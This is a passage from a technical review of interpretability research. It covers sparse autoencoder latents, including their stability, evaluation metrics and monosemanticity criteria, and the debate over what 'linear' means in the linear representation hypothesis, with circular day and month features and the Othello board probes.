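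*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 latents. One latent in that dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

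The researchers had chosen this latent because it was easy to test, so they also looked at ordinary ones. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict which tokens the unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

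This is good evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons. Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of "true features", based on what happened when they enlarged theirs. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this *feature splitting*. If the conjecture is right, a small dictionary would be a summary of a large one, and a dictionary's exact size would matter less than it seems to.

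### Why some researchers write "latent"

In 2024, OpenAI researchers used the term "latents" in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and tested whether their autoencoders had recovered certain "hypothesized features". A LessWrong post, *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, argued that calling the elements of a dictionary "features" was sloppy at best, and at worst assumed that they were interpretable or useful, which was still in question. The post recommended "SAE latent" for the tool's output and "feature" for the concept.

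Distinguishing latents from features lets researchers report as a finding that a latent is a feature, which the older vocabulary took for granted. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) presents evidence that latents active on a large share of tokens, which look like failures of training, serve functions in the model's computation. The claim that these latents are features would be trivial if every latent were a feature by definition.

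### Larger dictionaries and canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the idea of a true set of units. They call a set *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Lee Sharkey, one of the coauthors, had posted early autoencoder results at Conjecture.

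"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller autoencoder is complete by adding latents from a larger one, a method it calls stitching. If the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that it lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice. The paper compares eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding these latents to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

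To test whether latents were atomic, the team trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions learned by one of its earlier autoencoders. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The sparsity penalty probably causes such compounds, as with the red eggs and cubes. A larger dictionary can therefore both add missing items and merge items that a smaller dictionary kept separate.

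Bricken and colleagues had already seen latents both split and merge as dictionaries grew, and they expected small dictionaries to be less specific. But if large dictionaries also contain compounds, there is less reason to think that even larger ones would lead to a true set. The Einstein result is harder to interpret. The second autoencoder has its own size and sparsity setting, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The result shows that people can describe the Einstein latent as a sum of parts, but the model may still use "Einstein" as a single variable.

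Leask and colleagues did not know whether canonical units exist, but they still thought autoencoders could be useful. They advised researchers to try several sizes and pick whichever suits the task.

### Different seeds, different latents

Before training starts, an autoencoder's weights are random numbers, which depend on a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed the seed and kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. They then paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the vectors that read from the activations or the vectors that write the reconstruction, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that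 point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

Runs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents for autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these had accurate descriptions, so a single run misses latents that people would find meaningful.

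Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result from two transformers trained from different seeds. A typical latent from one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart from the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist, in some sense, beyond individual models. The two results are compatible, because a median of 0.72 leaves room for many poor matches, and several latents in that comparison could have the same closest counterpart. Bricken and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and an older autoencoder design, and Paulo and Belrose found that both make latents more stable. The effect of size is awkward for the 2023 conjecture, because dictionaries approaching a true set of features should agree more as they grow.

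Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one they studied would reappear in an independent run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents also lay within regions of activation space that did recur. For example, two runs can find the same plane but draw its axes at different angles. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), more stable units were also more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder.

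Researchers can use these results to decide which latents to trust. The defence is weaker for the unstable latents, because only the plane recurs, and the disputed claim was that each axis is a feature.

### Latents from random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so researchers can use it as a baseline for a trained one. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

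*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text had activated the latent. Latents from the trained and randomised versions had similar scores in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's result. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

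One possible explanation is that the text supplies the structure. A random network may preserve the pattern of a rare word such as "serendipitous" well enough for a latent to pick it out, and "responds to the word serendipitous" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random ones the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score did not capture this difference.

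The paper's title and emphasis changed between versions. The first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its abstract reported that random and trained transformers gave similarly interpretable latents. The January 2026 version has the present title, limits the similarity to "many settings", and calls the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies". The new title makes a narrower claim about scores, which is closer to what the experiment tested, while the old one could suggest that autoencoders find meaning where there is none. Both versions have the same arXiv number, so a critic citing the paper may mean either claim.

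*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. The researchers constrained either its directions or its activation patterns to random values and compared the result with a fully trained autoencoder:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

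They also made artificial data from known features. Ordinary autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. This is the more worrying result because it does not depend on a measure of interpretability, though artificial data may differ from a language model's activations.

The scores in the table may be too imprecise to tell good autoencoders from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, and recommended that researchers stop using two of its metrics. The other metrics varied more between seeds than researchers had assumed. This noise also weakens the case against autoencoders, since a poor test can hide real differences. Defenders can also cite *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which found that latents separate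 concepts better than the model's own neurons do. That supports the original comparison with neurons, but it doesn't show that latents are the variables a model computes with.

### How much performance an autoencoder loses

Researchers can replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text. They often report the result as *loss recovered*. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the error with the reconstruction and $L_0$ the error with the activations set to zero, then

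$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on LessWrong, Bushnaq argued that such figures make autoencoders look much better than they are. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single autoencoder into a model's residual stream usually reduces the model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

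A newcomer asked how this could be true when papers reported recovering more than 90%. Another reader answered with an example. If the normal error is 2, the error with the autoencoder is 3 and the error with the activations removed is 13, the formula gives 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. Yet a rise in error from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability. The percentage looks good because removing the whole residual stream destroys the model, so almost any replacement does better. Bricken and colleagues reported the same kind of percentage, 79%, for their main dictionary, though their baseline removed only the MLP block.

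Nobody in the thread defended loss recovered as a good measure. One commenter supported the comparison with training compute but also wanted to measure how well people can explain when each latent activates. Another pointed out that the conversion to compute is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful despite a large loss. Bushnaq had also warned against relying on reconstruction alone, because anyone can get a perfect score by keeping the network's own neurons.

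Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, tried to reduce the loss in performance by adjusting the language model to work with a fixed autoencoder. According to IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, this removed 30% to 55% of the loss. The method helps people who want a model they can inspect, but it is less useful for learning what the original model was doing, because it changes that model.

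In a later post, Bushnaq argued that even a perfect reconstruction could miss some of a model's features. A model might have directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. Parts of the model that look up facts about elephants would read the elephant direction, while parts that work out whether a person with allergies is at risk would read the furriness direction. The animal directions add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute directions, so a dictionary that used both at full strength would produce twice the correct vector. If it halved them, its values would no longer match what the model reads.

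One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals only combinations of them, since this model could not represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq agreed that it could not, but rejected the conclusion, arguing that describing the model by attributes alone would make the parts that store facts about elephants almost impossible to follow. Bushnaq suspected that such cases are common and proposed starting from the model's computations, then inferring the features from the directions those computations read and write.

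### Practical tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations worked better than probes that used the autoencoders' latents, and the team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority.

Probes have an advantage on this sort of task because researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Autoencoders need no labels and sometimes find things nobody had thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues had no reason to expect a separate latent for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, and worked out what it did only by decoding the strings that activated it.

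Researchers also dispute results on steering. The AxBench paper's subtitle says that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", while the title of a later reply says that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. In June 2026 an adviser to two of the AxBench researchers posted *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap with one verse against autoencoders and another against the rival causal methods.

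### Criteria for monosemanticity

Critics and defenders often use different tests of whether a latent has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from ICML 2026, lists five in current use. A unit may count as monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description in ordinary language, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components.

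Anthropic's Arabic latent passes some of these tests and fails others. When it is strongly active, the text is nearly always in Arabic script. Its description is two words long, and it consistently makes Arabic tokens more likely. But it does not reliably detect Arabic. In a sample of texts, it did not activate on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", where a different latent did. It probably also fails the splitting test, since larger dictionaries contain more latents for Arabic script.

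The training objective can cause latents to miss cases they should detect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that autoencoders fail to recover the true features when they form a hierarchy, even if the features are all linear and rarely active. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with L and another for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty is smaller if the "lion" latent also encodes the first letter and the general latent stays off. The general latent then looks like a detector for words that begin with L, with exceptions that seem arbitrary.

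*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. A unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The paper argues that the other criteria either give inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

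The Arabic latent is still a difficult case under these two criteria. Removing it harms predictions, which shows that the direction matters, but several latents contribute to those predictions, and the model may not represent Arabic as a single variable. Whether the latent meets the second criterion depends on what researchers want to explain. It may be enough to explain how the model recognises the script, but they need the other latents too to explain which token the model predicts after "al-".

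Researchers who accept this definition could still disagree about the right level of detail, but they would have to state which level they mean. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines monosemanticity differently, as not mixing unrelated concepts. It makes monosemanticity one of five requirements and treats the level of detail as a separate problem. The Einstein latent would probably pass this test, because scientists, fame and German are all related to Einstein. It would fail the ICML paper's test if splitting it gave a better explanation.

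## What "linear" means in the linear representation hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector by adding up directions, so it can only work well if networks store information in roughly that way. The *linear representation hypothesis* (LRH) is the claim that they do. Researchers have meant several things by "linear", and for nearly two years one influential definition conflated two of them. In 2024 a paper about the days of the week exposed the problem, and both sides changed their wording.

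### One direction for each feature

The idea is older than today's language models. Earlier systems gave each word a single vector, and researchers noticed that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". The same direction seemed to represent the difference between the sexes for many words.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition by calling a representation linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space", with several features represented by the weighted sum of their directions. They expected networks to use this format because linear functions make up most of a network's computation. They accepted that a network with several layers could store and recover information in other ways, but thought this would usually be inefficient.

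The definition makes two claims, that each feature has only one direction and that features combine by addition. The first means that a single number describes a feature. The second means that the vector for a French sentence about Tuesday is the "French" vector plus the "Tuesday" vector. A feature that needs two numbers, such as a position on a map, violates the first claim but not necessarily the second. For such cases, the 2022 article referred readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?".

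### Parallel words, probes and steering vectors

In 2023 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch published a more formal account of the hypothesis. In a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch summarised this line of work and described giving up quite quickly on whether the hypothesis was true to work out what it meant. Veitch found at least three notions of "linear" in the literature. In the first, the differences between pairs of words are parallel, so the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". In the second, a linear probe can predict a concept, such as whether the next word will be English or French. In the third, adding a steering vector changes one meaningful property and leaves the others alone. A concept that is linear in one of these senses isn't obviously linear in the others.

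To connect the different senses of "linear", Veitch defines a concept as anything that can vary in isolation and affect the output. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in sex, and "king" and "roi" differ only in language. This definition requires less than most definitions of a feature, because the model does not need to have the concept in any deeper sense.

The account then separates two spaces. One contains the model's final vector for a prompt, written here as $\lambda$, and the other contains a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ the model could produce. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives

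$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid\lambda)}{P(\text{king}\mid\lambda)} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The first notion leads to the second because, if the differences for all such pairs point the same way, a probe along that direction predicts the odds of the female word for every pair.

Steering a concept may need a different vector from the one used to read it. Suppose the direction from male to female words is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French words is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to $\lambda$ raises the log-odds of both a female word and a French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) also raises the log-odds of a female word by 1, but it changes the log-odds of a French word by 1 − 1 = 0. So (1, −1) is the right vector for changing gender without changing the language, even though (1, 0) is the right one for reading gender.

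Veitch removes this mismatch by choosing another inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The new rule puts any two concepts that can vary freely, such as sex and language, at right angles. The reading vector and the steering vector then become the same, and so do the three notions of linearity. The usual angles are partly a matter of convention, which makes this choice less arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that anyone can apply a random linear transformation to a word embedding and undo it in the next set of weights without changing the model's behavior.

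This gives "linear" a precise meaning, at least for concepts like sex and language in the space where the model chooses its next word. That meaning is harder to apply to days of the week. If they lie evenly around a circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday point in directions 51.4 degrees apart. "One day later" then has no single direction, and repeatedly adding the same vector would never lead back to Monday.

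### Circles for days and months

In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported that language models do arrange the days this way. They first posted their preprint as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and later retitled it *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

They define a feature with $d$ dimensions as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to some of the possible inputs. This is too generous on its own, because anyone could staple two unrelated one-dimensional features together and call the result two-dimensional. They therefore call a feature $\mathbf{f}$ *reducible* if some rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ split it into two parts,

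$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix},$$

that meet at least one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, or the feature is a *mixture* of parts that are not active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. The breed of a dog might be a mixture, since a text that activates "poodle" does not activate "beagle". An *irreducible* feature is one that no rotation and shift can split.

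The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because the second has to be zero when the first is at its maximum. Most points on the circle have two nonzero coordinates, so the circle doesn't look like a mixture either.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest amount of information that one part carries about the other, over all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. In the version Engels and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025, the days of the week in GPT-2 score 0.95 bits for separability and 0.475 for mixture. Even a perfect seven-sided figure with equally common days would score 2/7, or about 0.29, for mixture, because a line can pass through two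 of its corners, so 0.475 is not as high as it may look.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. If an autoencoder had only two directions for a circle, it would usually need both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It does better with many directions spread around the circle, each covering a small arc. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. The days and months also did in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

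A person still had to recognise the circles. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the days ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, the years 15th and the months 28th. With another reasonable way of combining the scores, the months ranked 105th. A co-author later reported on the forums that the team had looked at about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B and found only the days and months clearly interesting. Engels and colleagues did not know whether other multidimensional features were rare, had more than two dimensions, or had been missed by their method.

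### Whether the models use the circles

A circle could be a pattern in the activations that the model ignores. The team tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", using every starting point with every duration from one to seven days or one to twelve months. The models answered correctly this often:

| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
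|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing among the seven days or twelve months would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2's circular representations of days and months are evidently not enough for it to do the arithmetic.

For the other two models, the researchers intervened on the circle. They first fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" to a point on an ideal circle,

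$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. Then they moved the point. If they replace Monday's position with Thursday's in the prompt "Two days from Monday is", a model that uses the circle should answer "Saturday". They also set everything else in that activation vector to its average over the prompts, so that other traces of "Monday" could not interfere.

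In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The evidence was stronger for days than for months. The result shows that the circle alone can carry the information about the day, but not that the model relies only on the circle when the rest of the vector is intact.

The team also moved the point to positions that don't correspond to any day, using a grid of 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. The results for Mistral 7B implied that the model uses the angle to determine the day. This supports treating the circle as a unit, because an angle depends on both coordinates.

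Another test used the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, instead of one fitted to the task. The score was the original answer's average lead over the new one, so a lower score means a more effective intervention. The autoencoder's plane scored −2.01 and the fitted plane −2.58. But when the researchers applied the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect, scoring 0.03. An autoencoder can therefore find a plane that the model uses even if none of its latents is the right unit.

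### Olah's revised definition

The preprint's first title suggested that circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's informal notes for July 2024, Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 article, agreed that there was a problem but attributed it to the definition. He wrote that the work on circles had helped the team see that some of its writing was unclear. He said the 2022 wording "conflates two importantly different claims", namely that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

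Olah proposed to keep "linear" for the second claim, which has two parts. Under *composition as addition*, a network represents several features together by adding their vectors. Under *intensity as scaling*, a feature that is more or less strongly present has a longer or shorter vector pointing the same way. One way to write this is

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{v}_i(s_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the intensity of feature $i$, $s_i$ is its value, such as Tuesday, and $\mathbf{v}_i(s_i)$ is the vector for that value. If a feature has only one possible value, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction and the formula reduces to the one from 2022.

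Olah thought mathematical linearity mattered much more than the number of dimensions. Most interpretability methods need little change if some features are multidimensional, but if features do not add and scale, researchers have to go "back to the drawing board" on basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

Existing results from probes and steering vectors also remain relevant. Each point on the circle lies on a *ray*, a half-line from zero through that point, and everything on the ray has the same meaning at different intensities. A probe for Tuesday still detects one direction. But a continuous circle has infinitely many rays, with no obvious reason to single out any of them as the features.

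Olah considered a third requirement, that a linear function should read off a feature's intensity with little noise, but wasn't sure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. The requirement may matter for circles, because neighbouring points are close together. If a network has to tell them apart, it might bend the circle into extra dimensions, and a researcher who plots only the two largest dimensions could mistake those bends for noise.

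In the note, the team also admits that it failed to publish an appendix named in the 2022 article, which was supposed to explain how the article's definition could cover multidimensional features. The dispute over the word might have been much shorter if the team had published it.

Olah was not confident that the new definitions would last either. He recommended *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom the 2022 article had also cited. In the book, a class tries to prove a theorem about solid shapes and revises its definitions as counterexamples turn up.

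Lakatos's support is awkward, because his book also describes people who save a theorem by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. One could accuse Olah of something similar, since a result that seemed to refute the hypothesis became an example of it. But the new definition still excludes some representations. Suppose a network represented Monday with a short vector and Tuesday with a longer one in the same direction. Halving the Tuesday vector could then give Monday, when it should give a fainter Tuesday. That network would meet the one-dimension requirement but fail the scaling requirement.

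Even some ordinary features are hard to classify under the scaling rule. Engels and colleagues illustrate their definition with a one-dimensional feature that maps each whole number to its value. Halving the vector for 10 gives the vector for 5, which is a different number rather than a weaker 10. The rule works if the feature is "size", with the number as its intensity, but fails if the feature is "which number this is".

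### Tuesday plus Thursday

The days of the week show what addition does and does not mean here. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adjacent days are about 51.4 degrees apart. With Wednesday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, −0.78) and Thursday is at (0.62, 0.78).

Halving the vector for Tuesday gives (0.31, −0.39), which has the same angle and half the length. Under the revised definition, the result still represents Tuesday, at half the intensity. Engels and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the direction of greatest variation within the group represented intensity, which appeared as the circle's radius. They concluded that the full shape was best thought of as a cone.

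Adding the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday gives (1.25, 0). This points at Wednesday and is longer than any single day's vector, so a network that read the day from the angle would detect Wednesday strongly. Adding all seven vectors gives zero. When a text mentions both Tuesday and Thursday, the network therefore cannot store both by adding their vectors on the same circle at the same token.

This is consistent with composition as addition, because the rule applies to different features, not to two values of one feature. If a third dimension represents French, a French sentence about Tuesday is represented as (0.62, −0.78, 0) plus (0, 0, 1), and the network can recover both facts. This works reliably when the circle's plane is at or near right angles to the directions of other features, a condition Olah notes is sufficient but not strictly necessary.

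How to interpret the example also depends on what counts as one feature. If the seven days are seven features, each with its own direction in a shared plane, then Tuesday plus Thursday is a failure of the representation, because two features together look like a third. If the two coordinates are the features, every point on the circle is a sum of two one-dimensional features, and even the 2022 formula holds. Engels and colleagues accept this last point and describe their own hypothesis as a stricter version of the one-dimensional one. Their evidence for it is that the coordinates depend on each other and that the model appears to use them together.

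Olah suggested continuity as a different sign that a set of points is one feature. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single circular feature over seven separate ones. Irreducibility does not require continuity. The days in GPT-2 sit at the corners of a seven-sided figure with nothing between them, and they still score well on the paper's two indices.

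### Two revisions and a new title

The circle paper changed in two steps:

| | May 2024 | October 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "… Are Linear" | "… Are Linear" | "… Are One-Dimensionally Linear" |
| The hypothesis in two parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Footnote on the discussion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of continuity | No | Yes | Yes |

In the revised text, Engels and colleagues write that the linear representation hypothesis has historically combined two claims, that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's states are sparse sums of these representations. They dispute only the first. The original title denied more than the paper did, because their own hypothesis had always treated an activation vector as a sum of low-dimensional features, in keeping with the second claim.

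The footnote credits the earlier version with starting a discussion that "directly led" to a consensus on the two-part hypothesis. It also says the features are linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but nonlinear, in "the sense we mean in the title", because that subspace has more than one dimension. The published paper keeps this remark, although the title it explains has changed. The published footnote cites Olah's note and three other works, one of them from 2025, so the team must have updated it after October.

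In a June 2024 forum post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel argued that the interesting thing about the days of the week was their order around the circle, not their similarity or their shared subspace. A list of features and the texts that activate them would leave out that order. Calling the circle "linear" doesn't explain the order, because the seven days would add and scale just as well if they were arranged randomly around it.

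The new test of continuity resembles the one Olah had suggested, although the researchers don't say they took the idea from his note. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations from layer 30 in the plane of the seven days. The early phrases lay further towards the previous day and the late phrases further towards the next. This supports the idea of a single feature, though the evidence is a plot and not a measured effect on the model's answers.

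The revision also gave more credit to earlier work. Yedidia had already found that GPT-2's vectors for a word's position in the text form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Engels and colleagues therefore describe their circles as the first found to represent concepts from the text, not the first found in any language model.

It is less clear who prompted the change of title. The US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the research, lists the paper's OpenReview entry as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, so the old title was used there too. Engels and colleagues credit the discussion among interpretability researchers and do not mention the referees, so the published paper gives no evidence that peer review led to the new title.

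### How far the agreement goes

The exchange separated two ideas that the 2022 definition had joined, and later researchers have mostly kept them apart. Some researchers now treat multidimensional shapes, which had looked like a counterexample in May 2024, as part of the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, from 2026, includes them in its statement of the hypothesis.

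Researchers agree less closely on what "linear" means than the word "consensus" suggests. Engels and colleagues call a feature linear if it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, while Olah also requires it to scale with intensity. The imaginary network that represents Tuesday as a longer Monday would meet only the first definition, so by this report's standard the term is not yet settled.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, ICML 2026) divides the hypothesis differently again. It separates *linear representation*, in which the network adds features into its activations linearly, from *linear accessibility*, in which a linear function can read them back out. The second is close to the requirement that Olah left open. Three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why the two are separate. If only the first is active, with a value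 of 1, reading along the other two directions gives −0.5 each when the right answer is 0. Setting negative readings to 0 would correct this, but that step is nonlinear.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors, then examines how a sum could represent relationships. The vectors for red, cube, blue and egg add up to the same total whether a scene contains a red cube and a blue egg or a blue cube and a red egg. A network that can tell these scenes apart must do something more, such as using different vectors for the colour of each object.

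Researchers also call the residual stream "linear" because every layer adds to it, a sense that has little to do with features. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that there is nothing the stream is linear *with respect to* that helps interpretability much. Each layer computes its contribution from the current state of the stream, usually nonlinearly, so a vector added early can change everything that later layers add. A steering vector may still work, but adding layer outputs together doesn't guarantee it.

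These distinctions don't determine how much of a network has to be linear for the hypothesis to be true. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one on that question. Either form can be combined with either meaning of "linear", so anyone who reports evidence for the hypothesis has to specify both the form and the meaning. The 2022 article still contains its original definition, so readers who start there will learn the meaning that Olah has since abandoned.

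## Tests of the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers can easily find features that fit the linear representation hypothesis, but refuting it is hard because a critic has to show that a network represents something nonlinearly and then persuade defenders that it counts as a feature. The best-known attempt to refute the hypothesis began with a board game.

### The board inside an Othello network

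In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the move lists of 20 million random games. They gave it no information about the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not simply have memorised games.

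The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, compared with about 27% when trained on an untrained network's activations. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe's own computation could not explain the low error rate.

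To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that legal play could never reach. They concluded that the network used its representation of the board, and that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

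Olah disagreed and, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, predicted that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation. Wattenberg thought the representation was nonlinear.

### Mine and theirs

In March 2023, about five months after the preprint, Neel Nanda reported in the post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network represents the board linearly. The project took about 20 hours and was possible because Li's team had released the network and its training data. Nanda noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colours on even moves. The network predicts moves for both players, and it was recording whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

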